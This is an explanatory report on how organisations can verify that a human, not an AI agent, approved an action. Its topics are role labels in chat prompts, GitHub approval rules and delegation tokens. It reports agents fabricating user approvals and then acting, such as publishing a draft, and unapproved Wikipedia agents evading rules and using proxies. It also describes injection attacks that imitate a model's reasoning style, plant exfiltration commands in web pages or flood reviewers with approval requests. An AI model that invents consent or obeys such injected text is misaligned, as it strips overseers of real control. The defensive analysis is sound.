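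Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires human approval for decisions with higher stakes than a software release. It covers high-risk systems for remote biometric identification, such as one that compares faces from a street camera with a database. As adopted in 2024, the article forbids an organisation from acting on a match until at least two natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

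The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. It also doesn't cover one-to-one checks that people are who they claim to be, such as the fingerprint check on Ana's phone. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu excludes these checks from remote identification.

The requirement is not yet in force. Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometrics* reported a provisional deal to move the deadline from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* gives the same date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including tools for law enforcement and border control. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

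Article 14(5) doesn't prescribe any technology, so an organisation might record only two names. That would be weak evidence, because one employee with a colleague's password could enter both names, and so could an agent with access to both accounts. Two action-bound approvals would be much stronger evidence if each came from a different person's device and covered a digest of the same images and proposed match.

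Signatures can't fully establish that the two people worked separately, since the second might copy the first. The system could make copying harder by hiding the first verdict until the second person has answered.

### Attention, understanding and pressure

If Ana's approval passes all six checks, the company knows that someone who could unlock her device used it to sign this exact request within five minutes. Kodathala and colleagues distinguish this from the stronger claim that Ana saw what she was approving, which also requires the display to have shown the request accurately. The difference matters if the change later causes damage and the company uses the signature as evidence against her.

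W3C defines user consent as agreement that includes reading and understanding the prompt. People commonly indicate consent with a touch or fingerprint, but they can give either without reading anything. An agent can exploit this by sending many requests until a tired reviewer approves one. ASU limits how many requests an agent can send, merges duplicates and locks out an agent after repeated refusals, but flooding still worked against its simulated human approver 45% to 60% of the time. Ganesan's design asks for fresh approval only for actions listed in the mandate, but it's unclear whether people would read even those requests carefully.

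Understanding is even harder to record. The release system could log which files Ana opened and how long she spent on them, which would at least expose an approval that took four seconds. But even if the log showed that she opened every file and spent 40 minutes on them, it would not show that she noticed the flaw in line 2,000. To check that, the company would have to ask her to explain the change, and she could get the explanation from an AI model.

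Ana may also cooperate with the agent. Most such designs, including the one by Kodathala and colleagues, assume an honest approver, but a busy reviewer might prefer to let her agent handle approvals. A passkey that runs entirely in software on her laptop would make this easy. A separate device with a fingerprint reader would make it less convenient, though she could still touch the sensor whenever the agent told her to. *I-HITL* includes a stronger version of its scheme, meant to work even if the person tries to delegate approval to the agent.

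The signed record doesn't show whether Ana was free to refuse. If her manager stands beside her and demands the release, her device produces the same flags and an equally valid signature. The company can give her a private way to object and protect her when she uses it, but the release system cannot verify that the company has done so.

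## Do role labels inside a model's conversation keep speakers apart?

An agent that accepts a typed "yes" in its own chat window depends on its language model to distinguish a person's "yes" from the model's own writing and from text in a file or web page. Chat software marks the source of each piece of text with a role label, usually "system", "user", "assistant" or "tool". The labels carry no cryptographic signature, and experiments from 2026 suggest that models often judge who wrote a text by how it sounds rather than by its label.

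### How messages become one stream

On screen, Ben's messages and the agent's replies appear as separate turns, but the model receives them as one long sequence of tokens. These tokens are numbered pieces of text, such as a word or part of one, and are unrelated to OAuth's signed tokens. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* that the operator's instructions, the user's requests, web pages and the model's own earlier reasoning all go into this sequence. The model's only information about the conversation is this sequence and what it learned in training.

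OpenAI publishes the format for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Software turns each message into four parts:

1. Start: token number 200006.
2. Header: the role, which can be system, developer, user, assistant or tool.
3. Content: token 200008, followed by the text. The sentence "2 + 2 = 4." becomes 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13.
4. End: token 200007.

If instructions conflict, the model should prioritize the roles in the order listed in the second part, with system first and tool last.

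The three high-numbered tokens are reserved for marking structure. If someone types the characters of such a marker into a chat, the provider's software can split them into several ordinary tokens, so the model doesn't receive the reserved token. This makes it hard to forge a label from outside. But someone who runs a model on their own computer controls the whole sequence and can write any label.

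The application that calls the model always sets each message's role label, and the model never generates it, according to an early OpenAI specification reproduced in DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec*. Anthropic's *Working with messages* adds that the application sends the full conversation with every request, and that earlier "assistant" messages need not come from Claude. A faulty or hostile application could therefore insert a "user" message that approves change 812, and the model would have no signature to check.

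### "User" is the name of a channel

The label "user" has never meant that a person is speaking, though it sounds that way. The early OpenAI specification used it for whatever end users typed and also as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model".

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* tells developers to return tool results in messages with the role "user". A type field inside the message distinguishes the tool's output from anything a person typed. Google's Gemini models have also used the "user" role for tool results, and some developers blame this for odd behaviour. In beetroit's forum thread *Function call response should not have a user role*, one developer describes a model that treated such results as the user's confirmation that the task was complete, then called the same functions repeatedly.

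The "user" can also be another AI agent. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, hands part of a job to a second agent, that agent receives the instruction as a user message. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that the task then looks fully authorised, even if no person asked for it.

A person's words can also reach the model under the "system" label. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* advises developers using most of the supported models to use this label for a follow-up that someone types while an agent is busy. Applications can also use it to report events, such as a changed file or a new auto-approve setting. Anthropic warns against putting web pages or raw tool output there, because the model would treat them as instructions from the operator.

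A role label records only which channel the application used, whereas an actor-type field in a signed token at least records the issuer's view of who is acting. Even when the text under "user" came from a keyboard, nobody has checked whose keyboard it was or whether a program was controlling it.

### Do models go by the label?

Prompt injection is an attack in which text with little authority, such as a web page, gets a model to treat it as an instruction from someone with more. A model that reliably followed its labels would ignore a command in tool output, however convincing it sounded. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models do this by measuring which role a model internally assigns to each token. Their instrument, the role probe, works as follows:

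1. They took passages of ordinary web text that did not come from conversations with a model.
2. They wrapped each passage in five different labels: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning.
3. They ran the model on every version and recorded its hidden state *h* for each token, a list of numbers that the model computes on the way to its output.
4. They trained a simple linear classifier to predict the label from *h*.

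The wording is the same in all five versions, so the classifier can learn only what the label itself changes inside the model. For any token *t*, it then gives a score such as:

Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*ₜ)

This is the probability that the model represents the token as user text. A probe trained on real chats would be less informative, because user messages in those chats differ from other text in both label and style.

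The researchers built probes for four open-weight models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They first gave gpt-oss-20b a short conversation about gardening and changed only the labels. The table shows how strongly the model represented its earlier reasoning as reasoning.

| Labels on the conversation | Average score for "reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85% |
| None | 83% |
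| "User" on everything | 85% |

The label made almost no difference, because the style of the text was enough to determine the score. The same happened with text from 200 real conversations across all four models. When the researchers relabelled users' messages as tool output, Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, although it should have fallen to about zero if the label determined the score. The score for "tool" never exceeded 20%.

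Ye and colleagues then used this weakness in an attack that places text imitating the style of a model's own reasoning in a user message or tool output. They tried it on OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. On a standard set of 313 harmful requests, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 0–4% for the plain requests and for standard attacks. It succeeded less often on the GPT-5 models (17–52%) than on the others. When another model reworded the imitations to keep the argument but remove the style, average success fell from 61% to 10%. This is good evidence that style was the main cause, although rewording may have changed other things too.

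A second experiment more closely resembles a forged approval. The researchers hid a command to upload a secret file in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and they worded the command in 212 ways. Some versions simply claimed that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent followed the command 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. A code comment in change 812 that reads like a message from Ben could mislead a release agent in the same way.

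Labels still have some effect. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that models carry an internal marker of whether a message is their own or the user's. In one test, a guessing game, the model's part was to reply "Go ahead" if it had written a certain message and to guess if the user had written it. The researchers edited the marker, and whenever the model's part changed, it changed in the direction they had predicted.

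The two findings are compatible. The marker study presented the same text as the model's own message and as the user's, so the wording could not reveal the source. Ye and colleagues found that style outweighs the label when the two conflict, and an attacker can create that conflict. But they probed only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work.

### When the agent supplies the "yes" itself

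A model can also mistake its own words for the user's. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) warn in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* that such a model will treat its own mistakes as facts that the user provided. An agent that waits for permission may also mistake its own suggestion for the user's permission.

Gareth Dwyer, a programmer who uses Claude Code, described two such cases. In the first, from his *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (January 2026), he asked the assistant to preview an article and list its five worst errors. It listed them, wrote that they were all intentional and that the article should go out, and then published the draft. When he asked about this, the assistant insisted that he had given the instruction. In the second, it asked whether to continue a search for cheap flights, then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, adding that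 he would check the missing routes himself.

Other users reported similar cases. Dwyer's *Claude mixes up who said what* (April 2026) describes a case in which Claude asked whether to commit its progress and treated its own question as the user's approval. Young, on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Code sometimes wrote itself a message beginning with "Human:" while monitoring training runs unattended. It then obeyed the message, in some cases by changing how it monitored the runs. One reply describes an assistant that had asked whether to commit some work. When a notice arrived that a background task had finished, the assistant wrote "Yes, please commit" on the user's behalf. The user interrupted, and the assistant admitted that the user hadn't written the message.

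Dwyer at first suspected that the harness, the software around the model, was labelling the model's internal messages as the user's. Readers questioned this because people had seen similar behaviour with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a complaint about the coding tool Cursor, also suggests that the problem isn't confined to Claude Code. Ye and colleagues attribute such cases to role confusion in the model and warn that it could let a model fabricate its own approval.

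The full token sequence would help settle any single case. If the invented approval appears under the "assistant" label, the software labelled it correctly and the model misread it. If it appears under "user", the software either put it there or failed to stop the model from starting a user message. A screenshot of the chat window usually can't show which happened.

Both sides may be partly right. According to a release note from Anthropic, notices about background tasks now state that no human input has occurred, so that the assistant doesn't act on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". This fits the case on LessWrong, where the invented "yes" came straight after such a notice. The software may have delivered a message at a point where the model would normally receive a person's answer, and the model may have generated one itself.

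Nobody can calculate a rate from these stories, since they come from users who noticed something strange and wrote about it. Dwyer saw the problem several times in one day and then not again for months. He also mentions a pattern of it appearing when a conversation nears the maximum length the model can handle.

### What training and new designs have achieved

Developers have tried for several years to make models respect role labels. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models on an explicit order of authority, in which system messages outrank user messages and user messages outrank tool output. Ye and colleagues review later studies in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the model's output unchanged. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that training on role separation can teach a model to rely on a text's position instead of its label.

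Similarly, the probes scored text lower as "system" text the further it was from the start of the sequence, and inserting extra system labels did not change this. That may explain why models tend to neglect the later parts of long system instructions.

Some researchers have changed the model's architecture so that the role accompanies every token. A model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a simple version of this approach, it adds a second vector for the role:

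*x*ᵢ = *e*(tokenᵢ) + *r*(roleᵢ)

Here *e* depends on the text and *r* on the label, so an attacker who controls only the text can't change *r*. But the model's later layers still process both together, and they could learn to give more weight to style. Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to test whether defences of this kind separate the roles inside the model.

Ye and colleagues' write-up, last updated in June 2026, reports that the leading closed models now mostly resist the attack with imitated reasoning. They believe these models have learned to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like their own. If so, the models are still judging by style. The write-up also cites a May 2026 study in which Anthropic's Opus 4.5 failed against 11% of automated prompt injections and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed against 25%. Newer models may do better, but even 11% is far too high for a system that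 decides whether software ships.

Resistance to injection can also make a model ignore genuine messages. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 to resist instructions in tool results, and both may disregard a real system message that comes directly after a tool result. If an application passed on Ben's "stop, don't release this" as such a message, the agent might carry on. For these two models, Anthropic therefore advises developers to put the person's words in the same user message as the tool results, in a separate block after them.

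### Keeping the decision outside the conversation

Stronger signatures don't solve this problem if the model still makes the decision. Ben might approve change 812 with a passkey, and the release system might verify his signature correctly. But if the system then sends the agent the text "Ben has approved", the same words in a code comment could have the same effect. Putting the signature into the conversation wouldn't help much, because language models can't check signatures reliably. A separate tool could check it, but the model would receive the result as text too.

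The company therefore needs a gate, an ordinary program outside the model that controls the release:

1. The company gives the publishing key to the gate and not to the agent.
2. The agent sends the gate a structured request that names the change and its exact version.
3. The gate asks Ana and Ben for approvals bound to that version, through a channel that the agent can't write to.
4. It verifies each signature and the signer's authority, and stores the approvals where the agent can't edit them.
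5. Before it publishes anything, it counts the valid approvals for that version.

The last step needs only a few lines of code:

```python
def may_release(version, approvals):
    people = {a.person for a in approvals
              if a.version == version and is_valid(a)}
    return len(people) >= 2
```

The gate does not take the conversation as input, so if the agent invents a "yes" from Ben, the gate finds no second approval and blocks the release. If the agent wrongly concludes that Ben said no, the release is only delayed. However, an agent that can publish without going through the gate could still act on an imagined approval. In Dwyer's first case, the assistant could deploy the article on its own, and no separate program checked whether he had agreed.

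Claude Code's auto mode is a partial example of such a gate. A second model, called a classifier, decides whether to allow a risky action before it runs. According to Anthropic, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's prose or the output of its tools, so an agent's claim that "the user approved this earlier" can't affect its decision. The classifier still depends on the "user" label, so Anthropic also runs it when one agent hands a task to another, while it can still identify the instruction as the first agent's own choice.

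In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated the user's words as consent to more than they covered. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. A gate that looks up a stored approval for one exact version doesn't have to interpret what the user said.

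Auto mode also changes what a log of permitted actions means. Users had accepted 93% of the manual prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that the classifier replaces these prompts by default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. A fixed rule, the classifier or a person may now permit an action. The software company's log has to record which one did, and the release system should count only approvals from people. Anthropic advises against using auto mode as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

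## How do platforms mark automated accounts, and what happens when they rely on names?

Many organisations use a code-hosting platform such as GitHub as their release gate instead of building their own. GitHub counts the approvals on a proposed change, called a pull request, and allows it to be merged into the main code once it has enough. The release rule can use only what GitHub records about each account, so GitHub is in effect the issuer of the actor type.

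### Account types, names and commit authors

Suppose the software company keeps change 812 on GitHub. Three entries in the record might suggest whether a person or a program acted, and different parties control them.

The first is the account type, a field that account holders can't edit and other software can look up. Someone who signs up in the ordinary way gets the type "User", while a GitHub App, a program registered to act on GitHub under its own name, gets the type "Bot".

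The second is the ending "[bot]" in an account's name. GitHub adds it to the name an app's owner chooses. For example, Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, reviews code as `copilot-pull-request-reviewer[bot]`. Ordinary usernames can't contain square brackets, so nobody can sign up as "ben[bot]". But anyone with a GitHub account can get a name with that ending by registering an app.

The third is the author of a commit, a set of changes saved in Git. Git takes the author's name and email address from settings on the computer used to make the commit, and it checks neither. An agent can enter Ben's name and address, and GitHub will then match the address to his account and show the commit as his.

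Commit signing makes this harder. Ben registers a public key with GitHub and signs his commits with the private key, and GitHub marks them "Verified" if the signatures match the public key. The company can also refuse unsigned commits on its release branch. But many programmers set Git to sign every commit automatically, so an agent working on Ben's laptop could produce verified commits. Ana can also sign a commit that names Ben as its author, and GitHub marks it "Partially verified" only if Ben has turned on a setting called vigilant mode.

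| Entry | Who controls it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Account type | GitHub | Whether the account is an ordinary one or an app's |
| "[bot]" ending | GitHub adds it to a name that the app's owner chose | That the account belongs to some app |
| Commit author | Whoever makes the commit | Nothing reliable |
| Commit signature | Whoever can use the private key | That something with access to a registered key signed the commit |

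None of these entries shows that a human acted. The type "User" comes closest, but it describes how the account was created, not who is using it now.

### Who can approve a change that Copilot wrote?

Copilot's cloud agent can take a task, write the code and open a pull request. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a person who receives such a pull request for review can approve it, but the approval doesn't count towards the number that the project's code repository requires. An earlier version of the guidance is clearer that this rule applies to the person who asked Copilot for the change.

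Without the Copilot rule, people could easily get around GitHub's ban on approving their own pull requests. Ana could tell Copilot what to write and then approve the result, so one person would control both the change and its approval. SLSA's earlier threats page describes the same trick with a robot account.

The rule still doesn't guarantee two human reviewers. Suppose the company requires one approval. Ana asks Copilot for change 812, Ben approves it, and GitHub allows the merge. Only Ben had any reason to read the code. SLSA's strictest level would need Ana to agree to the finished change, but she made her request before the code existed, so it's hard to treat the request as agreement.

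The company could require two approvals instead, but it would then need a third person, because Ana's approval wouldn't count. GitHub's rule about who may review is stricter than SLSA's, which would accept a review by Ana. However, an administrator can still set the required number of approvals too low.

GitHub can apply the rule to Copilot because it can identify who gave Copilot the task. With another supplier's agent, it may be able to identify only the account that opened the pull request. If that account belongs to an app, Ana might be able to instruct the agent and also give an approval that counts.

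Since June 2026, GitHub's automatically generated release notes have named both Copilot and the person behind a Copilot change, in the form "by @monalisa with @copilot" (*Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests*, 2026). Before that, they named only Copilot, which made the person harder to find.

A separate safeguard covers workflows, GitHub's term for automated tasks, such as tests, that run when code changes. Workflows may have access to passwords and keys. By default, they don't run on Copilot's changes until a person presses a button. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* introduced a setting that lets a repository's administrators remove this step, which gives faster test results but removes a human check.

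### When Copilot's own approval counts

By default, Copilot reviews a pull request by leaving comments, and GitHub doesn't count the review as an approval. In September 2026 GitHub added an option, described in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, that lets administrators allow Copilot's approvals to count towards the required number. The option is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can control it for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and can limit it to certain files. If someone adds new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval, as it would a person's.

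Suppose the company requires two approvals for change 812. A colleague, Mei, asked Copilot to write the change, so approvals from Ana and Ben would both count.

| Copilot's approvals | Reviews received | Can the change merge? | Humans who approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Ana and Ben approve | Yes | 2 |
| Off | Ana approves, Copilot comments | No | 1 |
| On | Ana and Copilot approve | Yes | 1 |

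The rule has the same wording in all three rows. When the company wrote it, "two approvals" meant two people, because only people could approve. Once an administrator turns on the option, one person and one AI system are enough. An auditor who checks only that the repository requires two approvals would miss the difference, although the reviewers' names in the record would show it.

Copilot may also review its own work. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's full review to pull requests opened by Copilot's cloud agent. It is unclear from the September announcement whether Copilot's approval can count toward the required approvals on those pull requests. If it can, a repository that requires only one approval could merge code that no human has reviewed, so an administrator should test this before turning on the option.

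There is a good case for letting Copilot approve some changes. A second person's review adds little when a change fixes a spelling mistake in a manual, and waiting for it takes time. A company could let Copilot approve documentation changes and leave everything else to people. But if Copilot's approvals and people's approvals are counted in one total, someone may later rely on that total as a count of people.

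The company can avoid this by naming who must approve. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a rule that can, for example, require two reviews from the security team for any change to login files. If the company puts only people in a "human reviewers" team and requires two approvals from it, Copilot's approval shouldn't be able to replace Ben's. The company then needs to protect the team's membership list, because anyone who can add an account to it can add a reviewer.

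If an agent in a repository administrator's browser could also turn on the option for Copilot's approval, it might not need to forge Ben's. An enterprise administrator can prevent this by leaving the option off for every repository.

### The check that trusted any "[bot]"

Anthropic offers a GitHub Action, a ready-made workflow component, that runs Claude Code on a repository. It can sort bug reports, review code and write changes. By default, it can read and write the repository's code, so a stranger who could start it and control what it read might use it to attack the project. Anthropic therefore meant to let only users with write access start it.

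In *Poisoning Claude Code*, the security researcher RyotaK (2026) showed that this check could be bypassed. Before looking up an actor's permissions, the code tested whether the actor's name ended in "[bot]" and, if it did, let the actor pass regardless of its permissions. The developers apparently reasoned that apps could be trusted because administrators install them. But the ending doesn't show who registered an app or whether anyone at the project installed it, so a stranger's app passed just as the project's own did.

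The ending correctly identified every actor that got through as an app. The code's mistake was to treat being an app as proof of authority. This gave attackers a reason to appear as machines, whereas in human-only decisions they usually gain by appearing human.

RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 16 January. Fixes for related problems followed through April, and RyotaK published the findings on 1 June. Anthropic rated the reported flaws together at 7.8 out of 10, which is classed as high, on version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Anthropic also used the component in the repository where it was developed, so an attacker could have altered it there, and the change would have spread to the projects that used it.

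The Hacker News found no public sign that anyone had exploited the "[bot]" flaw against a real target. In February, attackers exploited a related weakness to publish an unauthorised version of the coding tool Cline. That case involved a workflow that let outsiders start the AI, so it isn't evidence that the "[bot]" flaw caused harm.

One of the component's two modes already had a better check, which looked up the actor's account type on GitHub and required it to be "User". The January repair added this check to the other mode, so apps can no longer start the component by default. The check confirms only that the actor has an ordinary account, although the function is called `checkHumanActor` and The Hacker News describes it as confirming "a real human". That was enough to stop strangers' apps but wouldn't be enough to count human reviewers.

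### Why an exact name isn't enough either

Listing the names of trusted apps, instead of accepting every name with the right ending, can also fail. *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, by the security company Wiz, explains that if a workflow trusts an app by name and no one has registered that name, an attacker can register an app under it. Wiz calls these "dangling" apps, after internet domains that an owner has given up but other systems still trust.

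Wiz also found a test for the "[bot]" ending in a similar component from OpenAI, but there it caused a problem only if a project's developers had changed the default settings to admit bots. OpenAI responded by adding a setting that lets developers choose which bots to admit. Anthropic clarified in its documentation that a bot on the allowed list doesn't need write access. This helps developers who read the documentation, but workflows that already rely on a name won't change until someone edits them.

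A safer check uses a stable identifier. GitHub gives each account a number that stays the same when the owner changes the username. If Ben renames his account, someone else may later be able to take his old name, but they will have a different number. For human reviews, the company's release system could use a check like this, with invented numbers:

```python
REVIEWERS = {70001: "Ana", 70002: "Ben"}

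def human_reviewers(reviews, version):
    return {REVIEWERS[r.account_id] for r in reviews
            if r.account_id in REVIEWERS
            and r.account_type == "User"
            and r.approved
            and r.version == version}
```

The personnel department supplies the list that connects account numbers to people. The type check would catch a mistake in that list, such as an app added by accident. The function doesn't use usernames. It returns a set of people, so Ana still counts once if she approves from two listed accounts.

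The release system has to get the account number and type from GitHub itself, because anyone could write them into a comment. GitHub can authenticate each notification with a secret it shares with the receiver, but, as with a signature, this doesn't show who was using the account.

The company should check an app's number, type and permissions in this repository. Even then, the app may be passing on somebody else's work. Wiz describes how outsiders can make Dependabot, GitHub's own bot for updating software components, appear as the actor behind a pull request. Dependabot's name, number and type would all be genuine, but an outsider would have triggered the action. OpenAI removed Dependabot from the accounts that its component trusts. A careful check therefore also covers who supplied the content.

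### Agents on ordinary accounts

An agent can avoid all of these bot marks by using an ordinary account. GitHub's terms let a person set up a "machine account" for automated tasks and take responsibility for what it does. The account still has the type "User", so the type check above would accept it, and only the company's own list would keep it out. The accounts that AISI's agent opened during the July incident were not on any project's list of reviewers, but a maintainer reading their comments would have seen no label marking the accounts as automated.

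Wikipedia has dealt with automated editing for much longer than most platforms. An editor who wants to run a bot there applies for approval by describing its task, and the bot usually goes through a trial run. If volunteers approve it, its account gets a flag that lets other editors hide its routine changes from the list of recent edits. GitHub applies its "Bot" type automatically when someone registers an app, but a Wikipedia account gets the flag only if its operator asks, so an account without one may still be automated.

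According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an account of that name edited Wikipedia pages about AI safety and forecasting and created several new articles. Volunteers who check new pages thought the writing looked AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March 2026. The account replied that it was an AI agent built with Anthropic's Claude, and added a notice to its user page. Gizmodo reports that editors blocked it for running unapproved bot scripts. The agent later admitted on its blog that it hadn't applied for approval.

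Volunteers identified the agent from its style and its own statement that it was an AI, not from the flag. Some editors doubted the statement and wondered whether a person was pretending to be an AI. One argued that this made no practical difference, since Wikipedia would respond to both in the same way. That is reasonable for deciding whether to block a disruptive account, but not for a human-only vote, where only the person's vote should count.

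One editor also tried a technical control, posting a string of characters that makes Claude-based systems stop responding. The agent stopped, but when another editor used the string about a week later, it had no effect. The editor whom the agent had accused of misconduct found evidence that the agent's operator had changed its code in the meantime. An operator can disable this kind of control, just as they can remove a voluntary label.

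Meanwhile, the agent had named its supposed operator unprompted. This was awkward for editors because Wikipedia forbids revealing a user's real identity and nobody knew whether the name was correct. An approved bot's operator is on record from the start, so editors know whom to contact when it misbehaves. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that the agent complained on its blog that editors had questioned whether it was "real enough" to have chosen its topics. Editors could answer that question only by asking the account, and they had no way to check the reply.

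A second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, was less forthcoming. It made AI-written edits to a range of articles, ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from home internet connections. After editors reported it on 19 March, it stopped and was soon blocked. The Wikipedian notes that both accounts were fairly easy to catch, so they are weak evidence of how many careful agents have gone unnoticed.

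Editors disagreed over whether their existing rules were adequate. Some argued that the rule against "bot-like editing" already covered AI agents, whatever technology they used. Others replied that bots are usually spotted by their speed and volume, and that an agent can easily edit at a human pace. The second group has the stronger point about detection, because even if the rule forbids an unapproved agent that makes five edits a day, nobody will enforce it against an account that looks like any other newcomer's.

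Wikipedia also tightened its rules on AI-written text that month. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* reports that editors may use language models to suggest refinements to their own writing but must review the suggestions before using them. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, said it responds to both humans and AI agents who use models to create content. The guideline lets editors remove bad text without first proving who wrote it. This approach suits an encyclopedia, where anyone can reverse an edit, better than it suits a software release, where users may have installed the code before anyone questions the approval.

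## What happens when a person delegates authority to an agent?

An agent may be using an ordinary account with the owner's permission. Suppose Ana will be on trains all day, and a new change, 813, still needs two human reviewers. She asks her AI agent to handle her review. Although she authorized the agent, the release system still has to determine whether its approval counts as hers.

The parties shown in the record determine what the release system can decide. In delegation, an actor uses authority that someone else granted and the record shows both parties, whereas in impersonation the record shows only the party whose authority is being used. Ana's private permission doesn't turn impersonation into delegation, because that permission never reaches the release system.

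### Three ways for an agent to act for Ana

Ana could let the agent work in a browser where she is logged in. She could also have the company's issuer give it an on-behalf-of token, which names her as the subject and the agent as the actor. Or she could register the agent with a service that confirms a verified person stands behind it, making it a "human-backed agent".

| Arrangement | What the release system sees | Does the approval count as a human review? |
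|---|---|---|
| Logged-in session | Ana | Yes, by mistake |
| On-behalf-of token | Ana, her agent and what the agent may do | No |
| Human-backed agent | The agent's key and an anonymous code for some verified person | No |

Letting an agent use a person's logged-in session is the easiest option to set up, but it leaves the worst record. If the agent approves a change with a backdoor in it, the log shows that Ana approved it. Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, told a webinar in November 2026 that agents should have their own time-limited credentials and never use a citizen's login, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*.

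A record can also leave out the person who authorised an action. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* (2026) repeats an example from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, in which a personal assistant called Ezra runs errands for four clients. A shop can't prove which client authorised a disputed purchase, because it dealt only with Ezra. If a bank notices one client guessing passwords through Ezra, it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three.

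An on-behalf-of token avoids both problems, but identifying both the agent and the person it acts for may not be enough. CrowdStrike's *The Identity Problem Hiding in AI Agent Deployments* describes an agent that handles personnel cases. The agent has general permission to read salaries, but should see only the salary of the employee whose case it is working on. A service can't enforce that limit if the token identifies the agent and the employee but doesn't include how they are connected. The service may then grant the agent too much access, and someone without that access could get the agent to use it for them. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

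### Passing authority down a chain

Ana's agent may hand part of its work to another program, such as one that runs tests. Eichholtzer recommends recording several facts about every grant of authority: on whose behalf the actor acts, who granted the authority, who may use it, what it permits and within what limits, whether the holder may act alone, whether it is still valid, and whether the holder may pass it on. For change 813, the main entries might look like this:

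| | Ana's grant to her agent | The agent's grant to the test runner |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted acts | Read the change, run tests, post comments | Run tests |
| Valid until | 18:00 | 15:00 |
| May pass it on | Once | No |
| Who can cancel it | Ana | Ana or her agent |

Otsuka and colleagues state the main rule for such chains, which is that each step must narrow the permitted acts and never widen them. If *S*ₙ is the set of acts permitted at step *n* and *t*ₙ is the time when the grant expires, a verifier can check two conditions at each link:

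*S*ₙ₊₁ ⊆ *S*ₙ and *t*ₙ₊₁ ≤ *t*ₙ

If Ana is allowed to approve changes but doesn't grant that permission to her agent, neither the agent nor any program further down the delegation chain can obtain it.

Limiting the depth of delegation keeps the chain short enough to trace and reduces the number of parties whose mistakes could matter. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for agents that spend money, allows at most five levels. It also keeps its eight payment rules, such as a budget and a list of approved recipients, where the agent can't change them. A separate module holds the signing keys and checks each payment against the rules. A payment that breaks a rule goes to the owner's device for a decision. The owner can freeze any agent at any time, and the module accepts an order to freeze or unfreeze an agent only if the owner's key has signed it.

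Wang proposes to test whether these rules would block at least 90% of unauthorised payments while stopping or escalating no more than 5% of legitimate ones. The design assumes that the agent can reach the signing functions only through the module. If the agent finds another way to reach them, it can bypass the limits.

Cancelling a grant has to cancel everything below it, and how quickly that happens depends on how services check grants. Biometric Update describes three methods. A service can keep its own record of who may act for whom, or ask an authoritative source, as online services in Finland do through the state's Suomi.fi system. It can also accept a signed credential that the agent carries, which works without a connection but can't show an offline service that the grant has since been cancelled. If the test runner's credential lasts ten minutes and nobody checks with the issuer,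 the test runner can keep working for up to ten minutes after Ana cancels the grant.

Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well, but that no deployed standard lets a service verify a chain of several steps. According to Eichholtzer, governments already have a strong ability to authenticate the person who approves an action, but only a partial ability to establish whom an agent is acting for. A way to confirm that a particular action falls within the agent's authority is still "to be built".

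### How a token exchange can erase the agent

Even a careful grant can lose its most important entry, the one identifying the agent as the actor, before it reaches the release system. Suppose Ana's agent sends its on-behalf-of token to the company's build service, which turns code into finished software. The build service needs to contact the release system, which accepts tokens only from a different issuer, so it exchanges the agent's token for a new one. The second issuer copies the subject, Ana, but leaves out the actor.

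| | Token from the agent | Token after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ana, type `user` | Ana, type `user` |
| Actor | Her agent, type `ai_agent` | None |
| Permitted acts | Read, test, comment | None listed |
| Issuer's signature | Valid | Valid |

The release system receives a valid token for a human. Since the token lists no permitted actions, a badly designed release system might look up Ana's permissions, which allow her to approve changes. The exchange would then have removed both the record that the actor is an agent and the limits on what it could do.

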